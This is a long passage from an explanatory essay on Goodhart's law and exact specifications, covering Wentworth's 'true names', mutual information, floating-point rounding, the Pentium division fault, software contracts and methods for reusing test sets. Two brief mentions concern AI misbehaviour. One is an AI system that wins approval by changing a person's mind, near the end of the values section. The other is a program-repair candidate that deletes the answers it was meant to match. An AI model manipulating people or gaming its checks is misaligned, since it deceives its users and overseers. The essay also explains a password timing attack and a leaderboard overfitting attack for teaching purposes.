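Of three neighbours, Ann and Cal prefer the park to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cal prefer the pool to the park. Whichever option a score ranks first, two of the neighbours prefer a different one. A score that ties all three doesn't match the majorities either. So no score can be exact for "what the majority prefers", but it would be odd to call every score a proxy, since there is no true ranking for it to approximate.

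In such cases, a person or group might do better not to maximise anything. In a passage abramdemski quotes, nostalgebraist recommends moving through the intermediate steps instead of jumping straight to a calculated optimum, which gives people a chance to find out what they think of the results. This also guards against a danger abramdemski describes, in which someone writes down a function that fits their preferences reasonably well and keeps following it after those preferences have changed.

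A system trained on an exact specification may still fail to meet it. Maier and colleagues give three reasons why training falls short of its objective: the system may be unable to represent the ideal solution, it learns from limited data, and the training procedure doesn't find the best settings. A network trained with a perfect definition of sorting would presumably still get some lists wrong. But the same definition can also be used to check each list the network produces, and a sound check rejects the wrong ones.

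### True names

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that some mathematical formulations of concepts keep working as intended under strong optimisation. He calls these formulations *true names*, and rejects the view that everything is an imperfect proxy and that Goodhart's law is therefore unavoidable. He thinks the skill of finding true names is rare, so most people have never seen it done and assume it is impossible.

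His main example is a secure electronic device that might leak its internal signals by radio. Its designers first make sure that the radio emissions have zero correlation with those signals. An adversary still recovers information by using more complicated statistics than correlation. If the designers instead make sure that the emissions and the internal signals have zero *mutual information*, an adversary can't learn anything about the signals from the emissions, whatever statistics they use.

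A small calculation shows why the two criteria differ. Let the internal signal *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the strength of the radio emission be *Y* = *X*². The correlation between them is zero if their covariance is zero, and the covariance is

average of *XY* − (average of *X*) × (average of *Y*).

Since *XY* = *X*³, its three possible values are −1, 0 and 1, which average zero. The average of *X* is also zero, so the covariance is zero. Correlation measures only how well a straight line fits the relationship, and the best-fitting line here is flat.

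The radio emission still reveals a great deal about *X*. If *Y* is 0, *X* must be 0, and if *Y* is 1, *X* is either −1 or 1. Hearing *Y* raises an adversary's chance of guessing *X* correctly from one in three to two in three.

Mutual information measures how much an observer's uncertainty falls on average. The usual unit is the *bit*, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Three equally likely values carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After the observer hears *Y*, there is a one-third chance that no uncertainty remains and a two-thirds chance that one bit remains, so

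mutual information = 1.58 − (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1) ≈ 0.92 bits.

The emission therefore carries more than half of the information in the internal signal, despite having no correlation with it.

Zero mutual information rules out such leaks. The mutual information is the average, over the emissions the observer might hear, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of *X* after hearing the emission and before. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. So if the average is zero, every emission that can occur leaves the probabilities of *X* unchanged. Any calculation the adversary makes has to start from the emission, so even unlimited computing power can't improve the guess.

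If the goal is that *Y* should reveal nothing about *X*, zero correlation is an unsound check because correlation measures only linear relationships. Zero mutual information is an exact check, since mutual information is above zero whenever *X* and *Y* are related in any way.

Wentworth's test for a true name is a proof, supported by experiment, that anything satisfying the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept. The argument about divergences is such a proof for secrecy. Wentworth's other examples include probability from mathematics, and force, temperature and pressure from physics. All began as vague intuitions and now have precise definitions, and the physical ones can also be measured with instruments. He added that one sign of a correct definition is a simple relationship with other concepts, as force has with mass and acceleration.

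### A secret that leaks in two halves

One reader objected that Wentworth's claim about the radio was wrong as stated, because two signals can each carry no information about a secret but reveal it together. Let *K* be a secret bit and *R* a random bit, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the device combine them into *E* = *K* xor *R*, which is 0 if *K* and *R* are the same and 1 if they differ.

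| *K* | *R* | *E* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Someone who learns that *E* is 1 knows that the device is in the second or third row, but *K* is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Learning only *R* also leaves *K* equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *E* and *R* each have zero mutual information with *K*. But someone who knows both can identify the row and read off *K*, so together they provide one full bit of information about *K*.

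If the radio leaks *E* and the device's electricity use leaks *R*, an engineer could test each leak separately, find no mutual information with the secret, and approve a device that reveals the entire secret.

The engineer can keep the same formula but has to apply it jointly to everything the adversary can observe. The mutual information between *K* and the pair (*R*, *E*) is one bit, so the combined test correctly rejects the device. Wentworth's statement that the adversary's effort doesn't matter is true only if the adversary has no other source of information.

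The same table also shows a success, because an observer of *E* without access to *R* learns nothing about *K*. This is the *one-time pad*, an encryption method that combines each bit of a message with a fresh random bit known only to the sender and receiver. Wentworth notes that people found its security intuitively obvious long before anyone could prove it. He also says that people repeatedly got encryption wrong, often with disastrous results, because without a proof it is hard to see which parts of a method are essential.

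### Real leakage is never exactly zero

Another reader argued that the example fails in practice, because no physical device has exactly zero mutual information with its surroundings, and nobody could confirm it if one did. Measurements can mislead. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins three times each, and both come up heads, heads, tails. Treating these frequencies as the true probabilities gives a mutual information of about 0.92 bits, although the coins are independent. More tosses would bring the estimate closer to zero, but almost never to exactly zero.

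Designers don't have to rely on samples alone. They can choose a design for which they can prove the property, much as programmers write loops that they know will end even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. The rules of a program are known completely, but people know physical devices only through a finite number of observations, so a proof about a device is always a proof about a model of it. Engineers can still use what they know about how their hardware works to calculate tolerances. For instance, they can make the radio signal too faint to matter with a thick enough lead wall.

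Wentworth's main reply is that Goodhart problems come from approximations that fail in some places, and that an approximation that is close everywhere is safe. Suppose a score is never more than *ε* away from the true value. Let *c* be the option with the highest score and *b* the option with the highest true value. Then:

1. The true value of *c* is at least its score minus *ε*.
2. The score of *c* is at least the score of *b*, because *c* has the highest score.
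3. The score of *b* is at least its true value minus *ε*.

So *c* is at most 2*ε* worse than the best option. If a score out of 100 is never wrong by more than one point, the highest-scoring candidate is at most two points worse than the best one, however many candidates there are. This bound does not apply to the long-tailed errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied, because those errors have no maximum size.

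The condition has to hold for every option the optimiser can reach. When a proxy fails, it is usually because the condition doesn't hold for some of those options. For example, the number of nails failed as a proxy once factories could make nails too small to be useful.

A small leak of a secret is safe only if the adversary can't collect too many observations. Suppose each use of a device reveals at most 0.001 bits about a 128-bit key, with fresh random noise each time. After 1,000 uses, the adversary has learned at most one bit on average, and learning the whole key would take at least 128,000 uses. The designer can therefore replace the key every 1,000 uses. Knowing only that the correlation is almost zero wouldn't give the designer such a limit, because a device can leak a lot even when the correlation is exactly zero.

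### The value of a proof from assumptions

The hardest objection is that designers may not know about every signal. A device may vibrate as it works, or two components that the designers treated as separate may affect each other magnetically. Zero mutual information between the key and the radio does not protect against someone who can measure the vibrations. So the definition covers every way an adversary might analyse the known signals, but it does not cover signals the designers don't know about.

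One of Wentworth's readers took this objection seriously but still thought that a true name would help designers organise their work. For example, an engineer who makes an adding circuit faster for some numbers than for others would know to ask whether the timing carries information about those numbers. Wentworth agreed. He added that a proof from stated assumptions can rule out large classes of unknown problems at once, and that if the result turns out to be false in practice, the failure reveals a problem nobody had known about.

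The one-time pad illustrates both points. The proof that its encrypted messages reveal nothing needs three assumptions:

- Each random bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the message and of the other random bits.
- The sender uses each random bit only once.
- The adversary sees the encrypted message and nothing else that depends on the message or the random bits.

These assumptions place no limit on the adversary's intelligence, equipment or patience. Designers don't have to list the methods of attack, including methods nobody has invented yet.

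If the proof is correct, which software can sometimes check, a message can leak only if at least one of the assumptions is false. A biased source of random bits would violate the first. For example, if the source produces a 1 60 per cent of the time, each encrypted bit carries about 0.03 bits of information about a message bit that is otherwise equally likely to be 0 or 1. Using a random bit twice violates the second assumption. The adversary can then xor the two encrypted bits, which cancels the random bit and shows whether the two message bits are the same. Electricity use that depends on the random bits would violate the third.

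Zero correlation offers no comparable help. In the example with *Y* = *X*², the secret leaks even though the correlation is exactly zero and all the designers' assumptions about the device are true. Checking those assumptions would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the criterion.

But a list of assumptions can also hide the difficulty. The assumption that "the adversary sees nothing else" rules out leaks through sound, heat, timing, magnetism and any channel nobody has thought of. If the other two assumptions hold, a leak proves that this one is false, but the proof doesn't identify the channel. The same reader concluded that true names can't make a real system safe against unlimited optimisation, but thought they may still be necessary because without them there are too many separate considerations for anyone to build a sound argument.

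### Formal goals and what people ultimately want

Wentworth's example refutes the claim that every specification is a proxy. The goal that an eavesdropper should learn nothing from a signal mattered before anyone had a formula for it, and zero mutual information specifies it exactly. Calling the formula "a better proxy" would be a mistake, because it is satisfied in exactly the cases where the goal is met.

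The example doesn't show that people can specify what they ultimately want. A bank keeps its keys secret to protect its customers' money, but a thief who can't get a key from the radio may persuade an employee to hand it over. Protecting that money is also only part of what the bank's owners and customers want. The recursive argument is much more persuasive when applied to these ultimate goals, although its supporters have shown only that nobody has yet written one down, and that some people and groups may have no consistent goal to write down.

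Wentworth says that the true name of human values, "insofar as such a thing exists", would potentially solve one part of the problem of aligning AI with what people want. As an alternative, he suggests looking for a *pointer*, a procedure that leads to the right values without anyone having to write them down. He compares this to the market for nails, where competition and makers' reputations lead factories to produce good nails even though nobody has a formula for a nail's value.

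A reader objected that markets do this only under fairly ordinary conditions, and would fail if, say, a factory owner could outwit everyone else. Wentworth replied that economists have a mathematical account of efficient markets, so they know when this pointer fails. His defence of markets is therefore again a proof from assumptions, and buyers can rely on it only where those assumptions hold.

A pointer to human values raises a problem that a pointer to nails doesn't, because someone has to decide which of a person's judgements the system should follow. Another reader pointed out that people's present preferences are partly inconsistent and sometimes rest on false beliefs, so an AI system can't simply carry them out. If the system instead aimed for whatever the person would approve of afterwards, it could succeed by changing the person's mind. Its designers would have to decide which changes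 of mind count as learning and which as manipulation, and they would be using their own preferences to do so.

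## Why calculators and interfaces hold up

The answer to 25 × 48 is 1,200 for every user and every purpose, so nobody has to interpret anyone's preferences to work it out. Long multiplication takes several steps, but someone who sees that 48 is 4 × 12 can turn the problem into 100 × 12 and finish in one. Calculator designers have looked for such shortcuts for decades, and any shortcut that always gives the right product is as good as the slow method.

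Speed and cost would be terrible targets by themselves, since the fastest and cheapest calculator would display 0 whatever the user typed. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, accuracy would be an omitted feature, and optimisation would drive it to its lower bound. Arithmetic prevents this because it fixes the right output for every input. The designer's problem is therefore to

minimise time and cost, subject to: output(*x*) = correct answer(*x*) for every input *x*.

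All calculator designs that meet an exact specification give the same answers, so a designer cannot gain speed by giving up accuracy, even after searching billions of circuits. The specification covers only the answers, so a manufacturer can still save money with tiny keys or a dim display.

A product can also fail to meet its specification. Harrison (2006), in *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, mentions that early versions of the HP-35, a 1972 pocket calculator, had several arithmetic bugs. These were plain errors that anyone could confirm with pencil and paper.

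### Correct rounding

A machine with finite memory cannot meet the constraint exactly, because the decimal digits of 1/3 never end. Computers usually work in *floating point*, a binary version of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of digits. The common "double precision" format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Designers therefore need a replacement for "the right answer" that a machine can produce.

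Most processors follow IEEE 754, a standard from 1985. As Harrison explains in *Formal verification of IA-64 division algorithms*, the standard requires the result of a basic operation to be the exact answer rounded to a number the format can hold. Engineers call this *correct rounding*. The usual mode rounds to the nearest such number, and if two are equally near, to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

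This rule explains a result that surprises many new programmers, which is that 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. According to the Python documentation's *Floating Point Arithmetic*, this is not a bug in the language or in the user's program. The calculation goes as follows:

1. No binary fraction equals 0.1. The Python documentation gives the stored value as 3,602,879,701,896,397 / 2⁵⁵, and the stored value of 0.2 is exactly twice that.
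2. The exact sum of the two stored values is 10,808,639,105,689,191 / 2⁵⁵.
3. This numerator needs 54 binary digits, one too many, so the computer has to halve it and divide by 2⁵⁴ instead. Half of it is 5,404,319,552,844,595.5, which lies midway between two whole numbers.
4. The rule for ties picks the even one, which ends in 596. Dividing it by 2⁵⁴ gives about 0.30000000000000004.

A test of whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 returns false because the sum differs from the stored number nearest to 0.3, whose numerator ends in 595. The addition was still correct by the standard, because it returned the correctly rounded sum of its two inputs.

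For a single operation, correct rounding is an exact specification. It allows one output for each pair of inputs, so two processors with different circuits must agree to the last digit. For a long calculation it is only a proxy, because small errors can build up even when every step follows its rule. Harrison gives the example of the Vancouver stock exchange index, which started at 1,000 in 1982. The exchange's computer recalculated the index several thousand times a day, each time cutting off everything after the third decimal place. This loses half a thousandth of a point on average, so 2,000 recalculations would take about one point off the index. After a couple of years the index stood at 574.081, and when the exchange corrected the error, it jumped to 1,098.882.

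### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, divided much faster than its predecessor, the 486, producing two binary digits of the quotient per step instead of one. The Pentium's method, called SRT after its three inventors, resembles long division in base 4, except that the digits run from −2 to 2. A negative digit can correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too large, so the processor can choose each digit quickly from a table.

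Let *r* be the current remainder divided by the divisor. Each step picks a digit *q*, subtracts it and multiplies by 4, so the next value is 4(*r* − *q*). The method works as long as *r* stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If *r* is 1.5, either 1 or 2 works, because they lead to 2 and −2, both in range. If *r* is 2.6, the digit 2 leads to 2.4, which is in range, but the digit 0 leads to 10.4, and no later digit can bring that back into range.

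The Pentium's table has 2,048 entries. In faulty chips, five entries that should have held 2 held 0 instead. Intel blamed a script that had left them out when copying the table. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, disputes this. He read the table from the chip under a microscope, counted 16 missing entries, and concluded that Intel had drawn the boundary of the region of 2s in the wrong place. The other 11 entries do no harm because no division reaches them. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had suspected a similar mistake from the pattern of wrong answers.

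The best-known wrong division comes from Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*:

| | Correct | Faulty Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | 1.333820449 | 1.333739069 |
| That quotient × 3,145,727 | 4,195,835 | 4,195,579 |

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, had brought the fault to public attention. As Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, he was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. He calculated every sum by two methods and spread the work over several computers. In June 1994 one of his results disagreed with a published value, and he spent months looking for the cause. On 4 October he found that sums from a Pentium and a 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. He narrowed the range and traced the difference to the prime 824,633,702,441, whose reciprocal the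 Pentium got wrong.

The fault could have been in Nicely's program, the compiler, the circuit board or the processor, so he changed them one at a time. The error appeared in other programming languages, in a spreadsheet and on two more Pentiums. It disappeared when he switched off the Pentium's floating-point unit, and it did not occur on a 486 with the same kind of internal connections. On 30 October he e-mailed people who might have other Pentiums to test.

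Comparing machines worked so well because correct rounding is exact. If two processors give different quotients for the same division, at least one is wrong, but two teachers who give the same essay different marks may both have judged it reasonably.

Intel had already found the fault in its own testing that year and was preparing corrected chips. It first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with the Pentium, and about a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

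Shirriff found that Intel corrected the chips by putting a 2 in every unused entry of the table as well as in the five missing entries. This gave the region of 2s a simpler shape, which the circuit could represent with 74 rows of transistors instead of 112. The designers could fill the unused entries because no division can reach them, so their values don't affect any answer.

### Random numbers and directed search

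Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong. Gwennap reports in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* that Intel assumed a spreadsheet user makes about 1,000 divisions a day, and concluded that such a user would get an inaccurate result once in 27,000 years. At that error rate, a million random tests have about one chance in 9,000 of revealing the fault, and it takes about six billion tests to have an even chance.

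IBM claimed that a spreadsheet user could meet an error every 24 days. Gwennap rejected this figure, partly because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates. Users' experience also supported Intel's position. Nicely points out that none of roughly a million other users had noticed the error in over a year. For five years his workplace left two faulty Pentiums in public use and offered a reward to anyone who could show an error that had come up without a contrived example, but nobody collected the reward.

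But Intel's estimated rate applies to random numbers. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted one millionth from each and divided them by one another. Relative errors of at least one in a million then occurred in one division in 400, which is over 20 million times Intel's rate. Ordinary arithmetic can produce such numbers. In double precision, 4.1 − 1.1 gives a result slightly below 3, and Coe had found that division by numbers slightly below 3 was especially likely to fail.

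Coe's work shows that a directed search can take much less effort than a random one. Another investigator, Andreas Kaiser, had tried about 25 billion random numbers and listed 23 whose reciprocals came out wrong. Coe, who designed floating-point circuits, recalls in *Undocumented Corner* that he wrote Kaiser's 23 numbers in binary and noticed a pattern. From the pattern he worked out how the Pentium divided and which table entries had to be wrong, and he found much larger errors than Nicely had.

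Even a blind search would make the fault matter if it rewarded errors, much as the payroll firm's scheduling software favoured the weeks that the program got wrong. Suppose a program tries random pairs of numbers and keeps the pair with the largest value of

*x* − *y* × (*x*/*y*), as a fraction of *x*.

This should always be zero, apart from tiny rounding errors. After 50 billion tries on a faulty Pentium, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one division is wrong. These errors are larger than ordinary rounding errors, so a search for the largest value will very likely select a wrong division.

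Pratt's lesson from the fault is that tests can miss an error when engineers misjudge which parts of a design are used. Engineers often try to test every part, but they won't write a test for a table entry that they believe no division can reach, so they will miss an error there if they are wrong. Edelman (1996) warns against concluding that nobody can test such dividers. One of the testers he describes concentrates on numbers near the boundaries of the table's regions. Another method, due to Bryant, checks the table instead of individual divisions by confirming that the remainder always stays in range. The proof covers every division at once, because each step starts from the remainder left by the previous step.

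### Proofs in place of tests

Intel began proving properties of its floating-point circuits in 1996, according to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019). By 2009 it relied on proof much more heavily. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* how they checked the part of the Core i7 processor that does its calculations. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and trying them at a billion per second would take more than 10³¹ years. The team instead ran the design with symbols in place of particular numbers, so a single run could cover a vast number of inputs.

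The work took about 20 person-years, and the team dropped the usual tests designed to cover as many situations as possible. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chips, the fewest for any major part of the processor. The first arose because the formal specification wrongly treated a condition as irrelevant. The second was in a piece of the circuit that the team had not yet verified. The third was in the protocol between two parts of the chip. The circuit followed the protocol, but the protocol led to the wrong type of error signal.

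### Contracts between components

The protocol in the Core i7 is an *interface*, a set of rules by which components work together. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas argued that each part of a program should hide a design decision that is likely to change, a principle called *information hiding*. He compared two designs for a program that produces an index. In one, every part depends on how the program stores its lines of text, so changing the storage method means changing every part. In the other, only one part depends on the storage method, and the rest use a few operations it provides.

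Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, described such agreements as contracts. A *precondition* states what the caller of a routine must ensure, and a *postcondition* states what the routine must deliver in return. For example, a search routine might have this contract:

- *Precondition*: the list is in order.
- *Postcondition*: the routine answers "yes" if the number is in the list and "no" if it isn't.

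A simple routine for finding a number in a sorted list checks every entry, which can take a million comparisons for a list of a million numbers. A faster one checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats, which takes about 20. The routine's author can switch between them without asking anybody, and whoever writes the calling code can find a faster way to sort the list. If both keep to the contract, the answer is right whatever methods they use.

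The contract also determines who is at fault when something goes wrong. Suppose a caller passes the list 3, 1, 2 and searches for 3. The faster routine finds 1 in the middle, discards the left half and returns "no". The slower routine would have found the 3, but the caller is at fault because the list was not in order.

A more precise contract can give designers more freedom, as Harrison found with division on Intel's IA-64 processors, which have no division instruction. One instruction supplies a rough reciprocal of the divisor, with an error of at most about 0.2 per cent, and a short program refines it. The last two operations in the program turn a good reciprocal and a nearly correct quotient into a correctly rounded quotient. Peter Markstein had proved that this works if the reciprocal is correctly rounded. When Harrison checked the proof by computer, he noticed that it needed only a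 slightly weaker condition on the reciprocal's error. The earlier operations could therefore do less work, and the program for the longest number format shrank from nine stages to eight. By Harrison's analysis, another program produces an incorrectly rounded reciprocal for 12 of about 17 million possible divisors, but its final quotients are all correct.

Harrison's proofs assume that the processor carries out its basic instructions correctly, so they depend on a contract between software and hardware. They also cannot prevent someone from making a mistake when copying a program.

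People choose contracts, unlike the value of 25 × 48. Manufacturers could have chosen many different spacings for the pins on an electrical plug. Once they agreed on one, it became the right spacing, because the goal is to fit the agreed sockets. Such a criterion is exact *by stipulation*. Correct rounding is also partly stipulated. For 0.1 + 0.2, two answers were equally near, and the standard could have chosen the other one.

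Because an interface is defined by stipulation, a test against it can establish exactly whether something conforms, but not whether it works well. A plug with perfectly spaced pins may still overheat. Likewise, in the Core i7 bug, the circuit conformed to its protocol, but the protocol did not serve its purpose in the chip as a whole.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

Users may also rely on behaviour that a contract leaves open. *Hyrum's law*, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that when an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody who depends on it, whether or not the contract specifies it.

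Suppose a routine sorts customer records by age, and its contract doesn't specify the order of customers who are the same age. The first version happens to keep them in their original, alphabetical order, and a firm's mailing program comes to depend on this. A faster version then returns them in a different order, which breaks the mailing program even though both versions meet the contract.

Strong optimisation of a routine makes it more likely that existing programs will break. A programmer who wants more speed but has to keep the promised results can change only what the contract leaves open, including unpromised behaviour that users have come to rely on. The contract is therefore a proxy for the goal "existing programs keep working", even though it is exact for the goal "the routine does what its author promised".

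One remedy is to stop users from relying on such behaviour. The designers of the programming language Go did this for maps, which are tables whose entries have no guaranteed order. They deliberately made the order vary when a program goes through a map, so a programmer who assumes a fixed order will probably notice the mistake early.

Timing is a more dangerous kind of unpromised behaviour. For example, a password-checking routine must answer "yes" exactly when the typed password matches the correct one. To save time, it might stop at the first wrong letter. Its answers would always be right, but it would take slightly longer when more of the opening letters were correct. An attacker who can measure this precisely can find the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, compared with up to 209 billion for someone who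 learns only "yes" or "no". A programmer can prevent the leak by making the routine compare all eight letters every time, which gives up the gain in speed.

A similar problem affected a huge number of processors. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain that affect how long later memory accesses take. In the Spectre attack, a program uses these timing differences to work out secret data. McLellan writes that the weakness had been "hiding in plain view for 20 years" and was not limited to Intel's processors. Unlike the Pentium fault, which broke the rules of arithmetic and could be demonstrated with a single division, Spectre works even on a processor whose every calculation is correct, because the rules for those calculations do not cover timing.

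### Conditions for safe optimisation

The cases in which people made something much faster or cheaper without harming its users have four conditions in common:

- *A fixed rule*: before the optimisation began, arithmetic, a standard or a contract had settled which results were acceptable for every permitted input.
- *No influence over the rule*: a circuit designer cannot change what 25 × 48 is, whereas one of GenProg's candidates could delete the answers it was supposed to match.
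- *Nothing important left out*: users needed nothing that the rule left open, or they had a separate safeguard for it.
- *Full coverage*: the product met the rule on every permitted input, including those that random tests would almost never reach.

The only problem with the checks on the faulty Pentium was that they did not cover every input. Engineers can fix that with enough work, because the rule and the list of permitted inputs define what they have to prove. Making sure that a rule leaves out nothing important is much harder, because that depends on what users rely on and what attackers can measure, and nobody has a complete list of either.

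## How far a finite set of tests can be trusted

Intel's engineers proved that parts of a processor give the right answer for every possible input, but most products have no such proof, so people test them on a limited number of cases. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, because a program that passes a thousand tests may still fail on an input nobody tried.

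Suppose a customer publishes 100 multiplications of eight-digit numbers as a test, and a contractor delivers a lookup table that just stores the 100 answers. It passes every test but can't multiply. If the customer then draws 100 new pairs of numbers at random, the table will almost certainly fail on all of them, since there are about 8 million billion possible pairs. The published tests couldn't show whether the program multiplies because the contractor had seen them before writing it. Testers therefore prefer *held-out tests*, whose items the optimiser has neither seen nor received feedback on.

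### Why selection alone costs little

A held-out test works like an opinion poll. Once a program is final, a tester draws *n* items at random from the cases it will have to handle and measures the error rate on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this rate differs from the true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). With 10,000 tests, the chance of a gap above two percentage points is at most about 1 in 1,500, and for three points it is at most about 1 in 33 million.

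Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the version for *k* candidates that someone has fixed in advance. The chance that at least one of them has such a gap is at most *k* times the chance for a single candidate. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured error rate is within

ε = √( ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*) )

of the true one. For 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this gives:

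| Candidates | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 3.0 |
| 1 billion | 3.5 |

Testing a million candidates instead of one only about doubles the margin of error, because large sampling errors are rare. Widening the margin from two points to three makes an error beyond it about 22,000 times less likely, which offsets testing 22,000 times as many candidates. By Wentworth's argument about scores that are close to the truth everywhere, the program that scores best out of a million is at most six points worse than the best one available.

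The bound is tighter still for a program that passes every test. A program with error rate *p* passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*pn*). If one program passes all 10,000 tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 0.03 per cent. If we selected that program from a million candidates, the bound rises to 0.17 per cent.

The formula is consistent with the payroll example, in which selection broke a link that usually held. It applies when someone selects a *program* and then uses it on ordinary cases, whereas the scheduling software selected the *cases*. A faulty Pentium would very probably have passed 10,000 random divisions, but someone who searched for divisions it got wrong could still have found them.

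### How feedback uses up a test set

The formula requires the candidates to be fixed before the tester draws the items. In practice, developers look at their scores and then decide what to try next. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the formal study of this situation, in which each analysis can depend on the results of earlier ones.

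Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much harm feedback can do. Suppose a competition has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

1. Submit many sets of random answers and note each score.
2. Discard every set that scores below half.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

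Each remaining set agrees with the secret answers slightly more than half the time, purely by luck, and the vote adds up these small advantages. A rough calculation gives the average result:

| Random sets submitted | Score of the final submission | Accuracy on new questions | Largest gap for as many fixed candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 50% | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 61% | 50% | 3.6 points |
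| 4,000 | 71% | 50% | 3.9 points |

The random sets themselves obey the formula. Only the last submission breaks it, because the contestant built it from the earlier scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that counting the bits of feedback gives a limit on how much that feedback can reduce the tests' reliability. Suppose a developer follows a fixed method and has received *b* bits of feedback. That feedback could have taken at most 2ᵇ forms, so the developer could submit at most 2ᵇ different candidates next. In principle, someone could have listed them all before drawing the tests, so the formula applies with *k* = 2ᵇ.

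Twenty bits are therefore equivalent to about a million fixed candidates, and with 10,000 tests the margin is still three points. With 1,000 bits it grows to 19 points. An exact score on 10,000 questions carries up to 13 bits, so about 75 such scores can supply the 1,000 bits. The true error may be much smaller, since few developers exploit their scores as thoroughly as Blum and Hardt's attacker, but the formula no longer rules out a large one.

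One remedy is to reveal less each time a developer queries the test set. Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which checks whether a result from the training data also holds on the test set. If the two agree, the developer receives only a one-bit confirmation. If they don't, the developer receives a figure with random noise added. The number of questions the procedure can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that the developer's results don't fail the check too often.

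Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, uses the fact that a leaderboard only has to show the best score so far. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is one percentage point, there can be only about 100 improvements, however many submissions there are. With many submissions, most replies are therefore "no change", and a short description can record them all.

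In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) calculate how far scores can be trusted when submitters learn only whether each submission beat the previous best. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million different sequences of results can precede the seventh improvement, compared with about 560 trillion if the number of improvements were unlimited. With 5,000 tests, the seventh record score is within 4.7 points of its true value.

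Blum and Hardt tried their attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. An ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became misleading, but the Ladder's showed only a small bias. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. This was a mild test because the contestants had overfitted very little, meaning that their scores depended little on chance features of the particular test items.

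*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. A contestant can also open several accounts and collect replies through each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

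For years, machine learning researchers tuned their systems on the same few test sets, which in theory could have made the scores worthless. To check whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two collections of labelled pictures, with 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

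Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Sampling error was only about one point, so chance could not explain the drops. The models might have overfitted to the old pictures, or the new pictures might have been harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing models. The later models came from more years of tuning on the same test set, so if overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost the least:

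| CIFAR-10 model | Old pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Older method, without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% |

The neural network's lead grew from 12.8 points to 22.4. Across all the CIFAR-10 models, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, compared with 1.1 on ImageNet. The rankings hardly changed, and the best ImageNet model fell only to third. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the group's first attempt, had found the same pattern.

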